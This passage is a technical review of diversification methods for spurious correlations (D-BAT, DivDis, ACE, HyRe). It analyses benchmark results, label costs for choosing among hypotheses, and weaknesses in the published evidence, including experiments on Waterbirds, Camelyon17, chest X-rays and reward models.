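The best network beats the second best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. ResNet-50 with labeled pretraining is best for both methods on Waterbirds-CC, and ViT-B/16 with labeled pretraining is best for both on Office-Home. But on Waterbirds-CC, DivDis with the same ViT-B/16 does worse than ERM. Both founding papers used ResNets with labeled ImageNet pretraining for Waterbirds, so their results there come from the most favorable of these ten choices.

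A user could not easily have predicted which networks would do best. The MAE network is the most accurate of the eight on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but it falls well short of the best on both datasets. DINO ranks third on ImageNet but fails almost completely with DivDis. A network's ERM score on the same task is no better a guide. On Waterbirds-CC, the MoCo-v2 network has the highest ERM score, and D-BAT improves it by only half a point, while the MAE network scores 11.9% with ERM and gains 44 points with D-BAT.

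Tuning may explain some of the gaps. The researchers used the same optimizer and learning rate for every network and tried only two diversity weights for D-BAT and three for DivDis. Each figure is an average of three runs, and DivDis's 49.4% with MoCo-v2 varied by 10 points across its runs. But the differences across the whole table are far too large to be noise.

Training more hypotheses did not make up for a worse network. The researchers tested this using each method's second-best network, which produced the Waterbirds-CC results for two to five hypotheses given earlier. On Office-Home, going from two hypotheses to five raised D-BAT from 61.9% to 62.6% with its second-best network, compared with 79.2% for its best network with two. The same increase lowered DivDis from 55.9% to 53.1%. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth hypotheses each scored about 45%, compared with 57.1%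 for its second.

Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, or finding a way to choose a good network automatically.

### Reversing the winner by changing the unlabeled data

The best architecture can also depend on the unlabeled images. To show this, Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 task for two networks, a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers. The true label was again a division of the ten categories into two sets of five. For each network, they found a spurious labeling that it learns more readily than the true one. The source data contained only images on which the true labeling and both spurious ones agree, about 12,000 in all.

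They then selected two sets of about 24,000 unlabeled images and trained D-BAT on each. The source data stayed the same.

| Unlabeled set | MLP's preferred labeling | ResNet-18's preferred labeling | D-BAT accuracy, MLP | D-BAT accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | always wrong | right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Second | right half the time | always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

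D-BAT works best when its first model is wrong on all the unlabeled images. This is true of the MLP in the first set and of the ResNet-18 in the second. The mix rate relevant to D-BAT therefore depends on which spurious rule the first model has learned, as well as on the images. If the network relied on the color of the sky, for example, measuring how often bird and background conflict would give the wrong mix rate.

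The result was less extreme when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer reached 76.4% accuracy on one set of unlabeled data, compared with 58.1% for the ResNet-18, and 68.1% on the other, compared with 79.0%. When the researchers shifted the unlabeled data in small steps from the set that favored the MLP to the one that favored the ResNet-18, both networks' accuracies also changed gradually. They expect DivDis to behave similarly but did not test it, because its joint training makes such an experiment hard to design.

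The high accuracies may not show that the second model learned what distinguishes the two sets of categories. The test images come from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, so in each favorable case the labeling the first model tends to learn is wrong on every test image. A second model could therefore score well by reversing the first model's answers on such images.

### Cheap ways to disagree

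D-BAT's loss favors such a reversal whenever a network can distinguish source images from unlabeled ones. The second model can then satisfy both parts of the loss by copying the first on source images and contradicting it on unlabeled ones. The bird rule has a higher loss at any mix rate below 1, because it agrees with the background rule about landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. On target data, the reversed model is right only where the first is wrong. If the first model follows the background, the second model's accuracy equals the mix rate, and it labels every landbird in a forest a waterbird.

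DivDis penalizes a head that reverses all of the other head's predictions. But a head that can tell unlabeled images from labeled ones could reverse the predictions on only half of the unlabeled images, such as the darker half. If brightness is unrelated to the other head's predictions, the two heads are then independent at any mix rate. ACE is even easier to satisfy, because two heads only have to disagree on enough images to meet its quotas.

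Daniels and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when the whole target set differs from the source. In their experiment on tampered measurements, the labeled examples are easier than the unlabeled ones. Two heads could use that difference to disagree on examples where no tampering occurred.

The loss on unlabeled data therefore doesn't favor the bird rule over the best irrelevant alternative in any of the three methods. Networks that find the bird rule must do so because it is easier to learn than the alternatives. This may be why pretraining matters so much. A pretrained network may already have features that distinguish kinds of birds, so a new head only has to use them, whereas a network that starts from random weights has to build such features from photographs in which the background already predicts the label.

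### What remains of the learning-order assumption

Just Train Twice and related methods assume that a network learns the spurious attribute before it fits the exceptions. D-BAT does not need this order because it keeps its first model, so if that model learned the bird first, D-BAT would still have a bird classifier. But it does need the first model to rely on one feature, as the theorem by Pagliardini and colleagues assumes.

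Daniels and colleagues explain that when neither feature is much simpler than the other, training tends to place the boundary as far as possible from the labeled examples of both classes. In the four-quadrant task, this boundary is the diagonal, which cuts through both unlabeled quadrants. The diagonal rule is right on half of the points in those quadrants, and a second model that contradicted it on all of them would be right on the other half, so neither model would isolate a feature. The researchers think this is why D-BAT had a low median score in their comparison of mix rates.

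A test on the standard Waterbirds dataset supports this explanation. ERM's predictions matched the bird on 84.7% of test images and the background on 63.1%. The test set is balanced, so a rule that used only the bird would have matched the background half the time, which suggests that the network used both. Daniels and colleagues then trained D-BAT's first model on background labels. Accuracy on the bird rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 33.1% to 50.3%. The second model was trained on the same bird labels in both cases, so the improvement probably came from having a cleaner rule to disagree with.

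Even if the first model relies on one feature, the second may not learn the other. With SimCLRv2 pretraining, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC was 9.2%, which suggests that it relied mostly on the background. D-BAT's second model, trained to disagree with the first, reached only 15.4%, so it did not learn the bird.

DivDis trains its heads together, so it doesn't depend on a model trained first. Lee and colleagues argue that it also works when one solution is much simpler than another, because only one head can represent the simplest. Its success on the four-quadrant task shows that it doesn't require a difference in simplicity. Instead of relying on which feature is learned first, it requires unlabeled data in which the core feature and the spurious attribute are close to independent, and a network that learns both before other independent features.

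ACE also trains its heads together, but it needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, along with gaps in the data between concepts. Daniels and colleagues support the assumption about gaps with the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. ACE also needs its heads to differ slightly at the start. If they were identical, the images most likely to show one kind of disagreement would also be the most likely to show the other. Each head would then get both labels for the same images, and training would not make the heads diverge. ACE's dependence on architecture is less clear than that of the older methods, because Daniels and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for all the image datasets in their main comparison.

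All three methods therefore no longer assume that the spurious attribute is learned first, but they still need the core feature to be learned early. Pagliardini and colleagues nearly say this when they describe D-BAT as searching among the few simplest hypotheses instead of taking only the simplest. If many irrelevant features are easier to learn than the bird, a few hypotheses will probably miss it. The networks without pretraining show that this weaker assumption can fail in practice. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC never exceeded 25%, even though the unlabeled photographs contained many birds on the wrong background.

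## Choosing among the hypotheses, and what that costs in labels

Diversification produces at least two hypotheses that fit the source labels equally well, so choosing between them requires other information. In the disambiguation step of DivDis, a person can label the target images on which the heads disagree most, label target images at random, or check which part of a source image each head uses. Lee and colleagues point out that all three methods give the same final accuracy as long as the best head is chosen. They differ in how many labels they need.

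### Labeling the images with most disagreement

DivDis normally uses active querying. For each target image x, it adds up the differences between the heads' predicted probabilities,

Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|,

and asks a person to label the m images with the highest totals. It then keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

With two classes and two heads, one label can be enough to choose between the heads. If one head classifies a gull in a forest as a waterbird and the other classifies it as a landbird, exactly one is right, and the label shows which. On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues needed only one actively chosen label to find the better head. With three or more classes, both heads may be wrong, and then the label doesn't help choose between them.

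A single label is risky, however, when the better head makes mistakes. Suppose a landbird in a forest looks like a gull. The head that relies on the bird confidently predicts "waterbird", and the head that relies on the background predicts "landbird". This image would rank high on disagreement, and its correct label would lead us to choose the background head. Mislabeling an image where the heads disagree and the bird head is right has the same effect.

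Using more labels quickly reduces this risk. Suppose the better head is right on 85% of the images where the two heads disagree, and the person labels one image in ten incorrectly. Choosing by a single label then selects the better head 78% of the time (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1). If the errors are independent, choosing by a majority of labels selects it 93% of the time with five labels and 99% with 15. Lee and colleagues used one label for the four-quadrant task and MNIST-CIFAR, but 16 for the photographs and sentences.

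With more than two heads, the labeled images also need to be varied. Four heads might follow the bird rule, the background rule, the "both" rule and the "either" rule. A landbird on water eliminates the background and "either" rules, but the bird and "both" rules are right about every such image. Only a waterbird on land separates the bird rule from the "both" rule. In the target data of Waterbirds-CC, landbirds on water are four times as common as waterbirds on land, and the ranking doesn't guarantee that the top images include both kinds. Labeling some images from each pattern of disagreement would be safer.

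### Labeling random images

Labeling randomly chosen images is less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them. But the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads, so the labels can be collected before training and reused for other models. On MNIST-CIFAR, labeling about 32 random images was enough to find the better head.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of random labels needed. Let the N heads have error rates l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_N on the target data, and let Δ = l₂ − l₁ be the gap between the best head and the next best. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate that a head shows on m random labeled images differs from its true error rate by more than Δ/2 with a probability of at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). If none of the N estimates is off by that much, the best head also looks best. The probability of a wrong choice is therefore at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal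 to δ gives

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

For two heads and 95% confidence, the numerator is 2 ln 80, or 8.76. The table compares the bound with an ideal case in which one head always identifies the bird correctly and the other predicts from the background alone. The gap then equals the mix rate, and a choice fails only if every labeled image shows a bird on its usual background.

| Accuracy gap | Random labels required by the bound | Random labels needed in the ideal case |
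|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 35 | 5 |
| 0.3 | about 97 | 9 |
| 0.1 | about 876 | 29 |

The bound is conservative because it must also hold for heads that make unrelated mistakes. On MNIST-CIFAR, the better head scored a little over 75%, and a head that follows the digit would score 50%. For a gap of that size, the bound requires more than 100 labels, three times the number that worked in practice.

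Extra heads have little direct effect on the bound. With 20 heads and the same gap, it rises only from 35 to 53 labels. But the best two of 20 heads are likely to be close in accuracy, and halving the gap quadruples the number of labels. When the top two are close, choosing the second best does little harm, and the same proof guarantees that the chosen head's error rate is within Δ of the best.

The bound assumes a random sample, so it doesn't cover active querying, which selects the images on which the heads disagree most. It also applies only to average accuracy. If conflicting images are rare in the target data, the head with the best average accuracy may not have the best worst-group accuracy.

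### Checking which regions each head uses

Inspection needs no target labels. Grad-CAM, a visualization technique, highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Lee and colleagues applied it to a random source image from MNIST-CIFAR. Both heads predicted the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Because the researchers knew the photograph was the core feature, they could choose the second head from this one image. Six more random images gave equally clear results.

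Lee and colleagues describe inspecting the heads as using nothing beyond what was available in training. It requires no new images, but the person inspecting the heads must know that the photograph matters and the digit doesn't, and provides that knowledge directly instead of through labels. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison with existing outlines of objects, such as those in the ImageNet and COCO image collections, which are another form of human annotation.

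MNIST-CIFAR is also an easy case because the two features occupy separate halves of the image. A bird and its background should often occupy separate regions too. But in Colored MNIST, color and shape occupy the same pixels, so a map of important regions would look much the same for both models. The reported examples come only from MNIST-CIFAR, so they do not establish how reliable the maps are on photographs.

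### Four labels against 128

A user with a few labeled target images could also use them to retrain a single model. To compare the two approaches, Lee and colleagues gave each method 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. One alternative was ERM trained on the completely correlated training set plus the extra examples, which all came from the minority groups. The other was Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a network by ERM, then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

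DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either Deep Feature Reweighting or ERM with 128. Deep Feature Reweighting needed far fewer labels than ERM, but DivDis was much more label-efficient than both, even when the examples to label were chosen at random.

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two trained classifiers, while Deep Feature Reweighting has to learn new weights for a whole layer, and ERM has to learn from 128 images that break the correlation between label and background, among more than 4,500 that follow it. ERM's result is unsurprising, since it does poorly on the worst group even with the 240 minority images of the standard Waterbirds dataset.

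DivDis had an advantage not reflected in the label counts, because it also trained on the unlabeled target images, half of which had backgrounds that conflicted with their labels. The alternatives had an advantage too, because assembling minority-only or balanced sets required knowing the background of each extra image. The comparison supports DivDis for a user who has many suitable unlabeled images and can label only a few. It doesn't establish how DivDis would compare with retraining if such conflicts were rare in the unlabeled images.

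### Results that assume a perfect choice

Many accuracies reported in this field come from experiments where the researchers chose the best hypothesis using far more labels than a user would have. Choosing based on the test results themselves is called oracle selection.

| Experiments | How the researchers chose or matched hypotheses | Labels behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main benchmarks | head with the highest accuracy on the images with most disagreement | 16 from the target data |
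| Lee and colleagues, four-picture collages | best head for each picture | test labels |
| Pagliardini and colleagues, Colored MNIST and paired images | model with the higher validation accuracy | a validation set with random colors or digits |
| Benoit and colleagues | best hypothesis, picked by an oracle | test labels |
| Daniels and colleagues | each head matched to a feature | test labels |

On the more natural datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues also used labeled validation images from outside the source data. For Waterbirds and Office-Home, these came from the same distribution as the test images. For Camelyon17, they came from a hospital in neither the training nor the test set, which is closer to what a user might have.

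Benoit and colleagues justify choosing with an oracle by arguing that the diversification stage is more critical, because no choice can help if none of the hypotheses is right, as with the ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds-CC. An oracle is also reasonable for measuring whether a good hypothesis exists. When two heads differ greatly in accuracy, a few labels would usually lead to the same choice as the oracle, and when they are nearly equal, a wrong choice lowers accuracy only slightly.

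Benoit and colleagues found that training more hypotheses didn't help even when an oracle always chose the best one, so poor selection cannot explain the lack of improvement.

### Tuning the diversity weight

Researchers may also use labels earlier, to choose the weight of the diversity loss. They may use 16 labels to choose a head and thousands more to choose the settings that produced it. For example, Pagliardini and colleagues chose the disagreement weight for their more natural datasets using the two models' average accuracy on the labeled validation images.

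Lee and colleagues claim that labeled source data are enough to tune DivDis. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, they varied the weights of the mutual-information and proportion terms and measured average accuracy on held-out source data and both average and worst-group accuracy on target data. The three measures rose and fell together, and a similar experiment on CelebA gave the same pattern. The prior in the proportion term also needed little tuning, because even a value of 0.1 gave close to 80% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

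They then compared DivDis with published results for three methods that reweight training examples. One of these, CVaR DRO, minimizes the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest losses. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard datasets, where the correlation is incomplete, after tuning on validation data for either worst-group or average accuracy. Tuning for worst-group accuracy requires group labels.

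| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 62.0% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |

DivDis loses much less than the other methods when group labels are unavailable, and it has the best result on both datasets in that case. But its 55.0% on CelebA, which is the same however the researchers tuned it, is far below the 81.1% that JTT reaches with group labels. The columns for average accuracy also assume labeled target data, so the table doesn't test the stronger claim that source labels are enough.

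Daniels and colleagues object that this claim should fail under complete correlation, because a model that learns only the spurious attribute already classifies the source data perfectly. Source accuracy gives some information about the core feature in the standard Waterbirds dataset, where the background sometimes predicts the wrong label, but none in Waterbirds-CC. Held-out source images can show that the diversity weight is too high, because the heads start to misclassify them, but not that it is too low. With a weight of zero, DivDis becomes ordinary training, which can fit the source data perfectly.

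Their alternative is the combined loss mentioned earlier, computed on held-out source and target data. It always gives the diversity loss a weight of 1, whatever weight that loss had in training. They tested both criteria on five completely correlated datasets.

| Method | Source validation loss as a guide to test error | Combined validation loss as a guide to test error |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | misleading: lower loss went with higher error | almost perfect |
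| DivDis | unrelated | good when the mix rate suits the method |
| D-BAT | good | good when the mix rate suits the method |

The DivDis row contradicts Lee and colleagues' conclusion, at least when the correlation is complete. D-BAT is probably an exception because its main danger is too much disagreement, which worsens predictions on source images and so raises the source loss.

The combined loss is only as good a guide as the diversity loss it includes. On the standard Waterbirds dataset, Daniels and colleagues got extremely poor results when they used it to select D-BAT models, so they used source accuracy instead. The selection probably failed because D-BAT can reduce its disagreement loss without learning a useful feature. No loss computed without labels can rule out heads that disagree about something irrelevant, so a few target labels are still useful as a final check.

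A user could also use the same target labels for both tuning and selection, by treating the heads from every setting as candidates. For Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues tried four values for each of the two weights, giving 16 settings and 32 heads. By their bound, labels for about 360 randomly chosen target examples would be enough to pick, with 95% confidence, a head whose error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best head's. The number actually needed is probably much lower, but choosing among 32 heads clearly takes more labels than choosing between two.

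### Keeping every hypothesis

A user with no target labels can keep all the hypotheses and average their probabilities. If one model classifies by the bird and the other by the background, both with certainty, the average is certain about a gull at sea but gives each class 50% for a gull in a forest. The average doesn't classify the second image, but it indicates that the training data don't determine the answer.

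Pagliardini and colleagues tested this use of D-BAT on networks trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They mixed images of a zero and a one in the proportions 1 − t and t, with t running from −1 to 2. Only t = 0 and t = 1 give real digits, so a good model should be confident there and uncertain elsewhere. They trained D-BAT ensembles of two networks, using the digits 2 to 9 as unlabeled data, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and became confident again when t was far below 0 or far above 1. D-BAT ensembles were uncertain at those extremes too, although the degree of uncertainty varied considerably between runs. All the ensembles classified real digits with about 99% accuracy.

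The CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, in which D-BAT ensembles were less confident about unfamiliar photographs, also included MC-Dropout. This method estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network and comparing the resulting predictions. It was overconfident in the same way as ordinary ensembles.

Using uncertainty estimates saves labels before deployment but may require human decisions afterward. If bird and background conflict in half of the incoming photographs, a system that refers every disagreement to a person would send them half the photographs. Labeling a few photographs at the start would take much less work. Averaging the models' predictions can still be a reasonable way to classify when the models have partly learned the same features. On Office-Home, the average of two D-BAT models was 1.6 points more accurate than the better model alone, but on the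 standard Waterbirds dataset it was 1.2 points less accurate.

### Reweighting hypotheses from a few examples

Between picking one head and averaging them equally, a user can give more weight to the heads that do well on a few labeled examples. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, two of the researchers behind DivDis, developed this idea with others in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024). Lee, Williams and colleagues (2026) published the work in a journal as *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Their method, HyRe, gives head k the weight

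wₖ ∝ exp(−Lₖ),

where Lₖ is the head's loss on the labeled examples, and then predicts with the weighted average. The network's weights don't change.

HyRe normally counts errors as its loss, so each mistake multiplies a head's weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Cross-entropy is a more common loss, but it has no upper limit, so one bad label can nearly eliminate a good head. Suppose someone has labeled a landbird on land "waterbird", and two heads with equal weights both correctly predict "landbird", the better one with a probability of 0.999 and the other with 0.9. Cross-entropy would reduce the better head's weight to a hundredth of the other's because it was more confident. Counting errors would keep their weights equal, since both heads disagree with the label.

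The main experiments concern reward models, which score a language model's answers by how well they match people's preferences. Training data that combine many people's preferences don't determine what a particular user wants, much as data in which a spurious attribute is perfectly correlated with the label don't determine which feature matters. Lee, Williams and colleagues attached 100 small heads to an existing reward model. They kept the heads diverse by adding a different fixed random function, called a prior network, to each one, rather than by using a disagreement loss on unlabeled target data.

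On one set of questions that a model should decline to answer, using cross-entropy gave slightly higher accuracy than using error counts with one labeled example (62.5% versus 60.8%), but lower accuracy with ten (62.3% versus 71.3%).

Results on RewardBench, a collection of such tests, show how much can still be improved. Labels are counted separately for each dataset in the collection, so the total number of labels is higher than it appears from the column headings.

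| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best weights, found with test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

For the smaller model, using one label gave worse results than equal weights, and matching the original took five labels. With ten labels, both models were still more than two points below what the same heads could achieve with the best weights. Choosing among 100 similar heads is evidently harder than choosing between two that disagree on half of the images.

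HyRe remained accurate when most of its labeled examples came from the wrong source. When only a tenth came from a mathematics dataset and the rest from an unrelated one, accuracy on the mathematics dataset was 98.9%. It was 99.7% with mathematics examples alone and 72.6% with none.

Like DivDis, HyRe can only use what its heads have already learned. On four datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including wildlife-camera photographs and satellite images, it did no better than weighting the heads equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that none of the heads had learned the behavior those datasets required. HyRe also needs a small batch of labeled examples before it can adapt. Shamsi (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, similarly argues for keeping several hypotheses when adapting a trained model during use, instead of optimizing a single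 one.

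## Results on partial and naturally occurring correlations

Most of the results so far come from datasets in which researchers deleted the exceptions to the correlation or paired the features by hand. In data collected for other purposes, a shortcut rarely matches the label exactly, and often nobody knows what the shortcut is. A few experiments test diversification on such data, but their gains are harder to attribute to disagreement.

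### Tumor detection in unseen hospitals

Camelyon17 consists of small image patches from lymph node sections, and the task is to tell tumor from normal tissue. The training, validation and test patches come from different hospitals, so a classifier has to work on tissue from a hospital that was not in its training data. Neither founding paper identifies a spurious attribute in Camelyon17. The table gives accuracy on the test hospital and the variation between runs.

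| Method | Source of unlabeled patches | Better model or head | Average of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 80.3% ± 0.4 | 80.9% ± 1.5 |
| D-BAT | test hospital | 93.1% ± 0.3 | 91.9% ± 0.4 |
| D-BAT | validation hospital | 88.8% ± 1.4 | 85.9% ± 0.9 |
| DivDis | validation hospital | 90.4% ± 1.8 | – |

The fairest comparison for DivDis's 90.4% is D-BAT's 88.8%, since both methods used unlabeled patches from the validation hospital. The difference is within the variation between runs. The networks also differed. Pagliardini and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for D-BAT, while Benoit and colleagues list a DenseNet-121 for DivDis. Lee and colleagues report no ERM result on Camelyon17, so we don't know how much DivDis improved on ordinary training.

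DivDis has been compared with five other methods that use unlabeled data. The best of them, a self-training method called Noisy Student, reached 86.7%, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. The gradient method that Teney and colleagues published in 2022 reached 82.5%. The comparison is not tightly controlled, because the figures for the five methods come from an earlier benchmark paper and DivDis by default also uses 16 target labels to choose its head.

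D-BAT's large gain did not extend to Office-Home, where the training and test images differ in style. With unlabeled images in the test style, its better model scored 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for ERM. With unlabeled images in a third style, both scored 51.7%. DivDis scored below ERM with seven of the ten networks that Benoit and colleagues tried. One possible reason is that Office-Home has 65 classes. With two classes, a model that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, but with 65 it could give any of 64 other answers. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because D-BAT did well on Colored MNIST, which has ten.

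### What a weight of one millionth can do

The best disagreement weight for D-BAT on Camelyon17 was 10⁻⁶, which makes it doubtful that disagreement produced the gain. When the second model trains on a labeled patch, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's log-odds has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. For an unlabeled patch, the gradient of the agreement loss is at most 1, so its weighted size is at most 10⁻⁶. A labeled patch that the model already classifies correctly with 99% confidence therefore has a gradient at least 10,000 times as large as that of any unlabeled patch. The two can be equal only if that confidence reaches 99.9999%.

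Many small pushes in the same direction can still add up, especially once the network has fitted the source labels. But the second model did not end up contradicting the first on most patches. The first model is an ordinary ERM network, so it should be right on about 80% of the test patches, and a model that always contradicted it would be right on only about 20%. To reach 93.1%, the second model must agree with the first on at least about 73% of the patches. If disagreement helped, its effect was slight and did not work the way the theorem about two binary features describes.

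The 12.8-point gain is unlikely to be luck, since ERM's accuracy varied by less than half a point between runs. Something in the second stage of training must have made a difference, but it may have been the unlabeled patches themselves rather than the disagreement. A ResNet-50 has batch-normalization layers, which rescale features using averages over the images that pass through the network in training. If the unlabeled patches passed through these layers, the averages would have adapted to the new hospital's staining even without a disagreement loss. This would also explain why patches from the test hospital helped more than patches from another hospital.

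That explanation is a conjecture, but a simple control could test it by training the second model on the same labeled and unlabeled patches with a disagreement weight of zero. Pagliardini and colleagues tried six weights from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶, but not zero. Their two reasons for preferring small weights, given earlier, explain why a large weight does harm but not why such a small one helps so much.

The evidence for DivDis has a similar gap. For Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues report no version without the mutual-information term, and they don't list the loss weights, though they do for seven other tasks. On Waterbirds-CC, their comparison with an ordinary two-member ensemble did show that the diversity loss was essential. Benoit and colleagues list settings for both methods on Camelyon17, but their comparison of networks covers only Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home.

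### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can use a known shortcut, the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads on CXR-14, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to see whether one head would rely on the lung instead of the drain. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also calculated AUC separately for patients with and without a drain.

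| Method | Accuracy | AUC, all patients | AUC, drain | AUC, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.3% | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 89.8% | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 93.4% | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. The improvement exceeds the variation between runs, which was at most 0.007 for this group, but it is small in practice because the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell only from 28.3% to 26.3%. The AUC gap between treated and untreated patients shrank from 0.187 to 0.165. Part of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the drain, since untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see.

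Comparing DivDis with pseudo-labeling, another form of self-training, helps separate the effect of diversity from the effect of having more images. Pseudo-labeling raised the AUC for untreated patients by 0.004, so most of DivDis's gain of 0.020 probably does not come from the extra images. This is better evidence for diversification than Camelyon17 provides, although DivDis and pseudo-labeling differ in more than the diversity loss.

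The rise in accuracy from 88.3% to 93.4% overstates how much the classifier improved. Lee and colleagues attribute the better overall figures to the improvement on untreated patients, but overall AUC rose by only 0.008, and pseudo-labeling reached almost the same AUC with much lower accuracy. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks the X-rays, while accuracy also depends on the cutoff between healthy and ill. Most of the extra accuracy therefore probably came from a better cutoff, perhaps because the proportion term in DivDis controls how many images each head classifies as positive.

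Lee and colleagues sampled DivDis's unlabeled images so that half showed a drain and half did not. This required knowing which images contained drains, and a user might not know that. A user who does know could instead use that information to give more weight to untreated patients in training, because the correlation here is incomplete. The experiment did not include this alternative.

Balancing the drains doesn't make them independent of the disease, either. Suppose that everyone with a drain has a collapsed lung, and so does a third of the patients without one. Then one sixth of the balanced set has the disease but no drain, and no one has a drain without the disease. If one head predicted the drain and the other predicted the disease, their mutual information would be 0.32, so DivDis would penalize the pair we want. The real proportions may be more favorable, but balancing the unlabeled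 set only by drains doesn't guarantee that.

### Waterbirds with its minority images

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested the three main methods on the standard Waterbirds dataset, with the 240 minority images left in. They trained two hypotheses with each method and used test labels to match one to the bird and the other to the background. For the last column of the table, they trained the background hypothesis on background labels instead of bird labels.

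| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group | Bird, worst group, with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 | 75.6% ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 | 66.9% ± 3.2 |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 | 54.3% ± 8.8 |
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 | 50.3% ± 5.4 |

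ACE and DivDis can both improve on ERM when some exceptions are present, but the difference between 70.9% and 67.7% is too small to rank them. ACE did well with a bound of 0.5, which matches the mix rate of the original validation set, but was barely better than ERM with a bound of 0.1.

Because of the minority images, a head that uses only the background can no longer fit all the source labels. It gets 240 images wrong, and we calculate that its average cross-entropy cannot fall below about 0.17, even with optimal confidence. Daniels and colleagues point out that these images are effectively mislabeled examples for learning the background. The source loss therefore encourages both heads to use the bird, unless a head memorizes the minority images and uses the background for the rest.

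That pull seems to do little harm to the bird classifier when the heads train together. Supplying background labels raised DivDis's background accuracy from 72.9% to 92.4% but left its worst-group accuracy on birds almost unchanged. For ACE with a bound of 0.5, worst-group accuracy rose by 4.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

D-BAT is affected more because its first model is frozen. Even when that model learned from background labels, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy only roughly matched ERM's.

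The large disagreement weight probably made matters worse. Daniels and colleagues reused the settings from their experiments on complete correlation, where D-BAT's weight for Waterbirds-CC was 0.15. Pagliardini and colleagues had found 10⁻⁴ to be best on the standard dataset. Landbirds on water make up 3.8% of the labeled images and about 40% of the target images. If the first model classifies them correctly and with certainty, then by the formula given earlier, the second model's best prediction assigns the correct label a probability of 0.39 with a weight of 0.15, and 0.999 with a weight of 10⁻⁴. With the larger weight, the disagreement loss outweighs the minority images' labels.

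Daniels and colleagues also trained for much less time, splitting five epochs evenly between the two D-BAT models, while Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. In the original experiments, D-BAT's better model reached 88.7% average accuracy on the standard dataset, compared with 86.0% for ERM. The 33.1% therefore shows how badly D-BAT can fail with unsuitable settings, not how well it performs when carefully tuned on labeled validation data.

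None of the methods in the table is an obvious choice when the training data includes exceptions to the correlation. Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on this dataset, though it used group labels for tuning. DivDis itself scored 81.0% without group labels in Lee and colleagues' own experiments, so differences in training can matter more than the choice between these methods.

### Detecting falsified measurements

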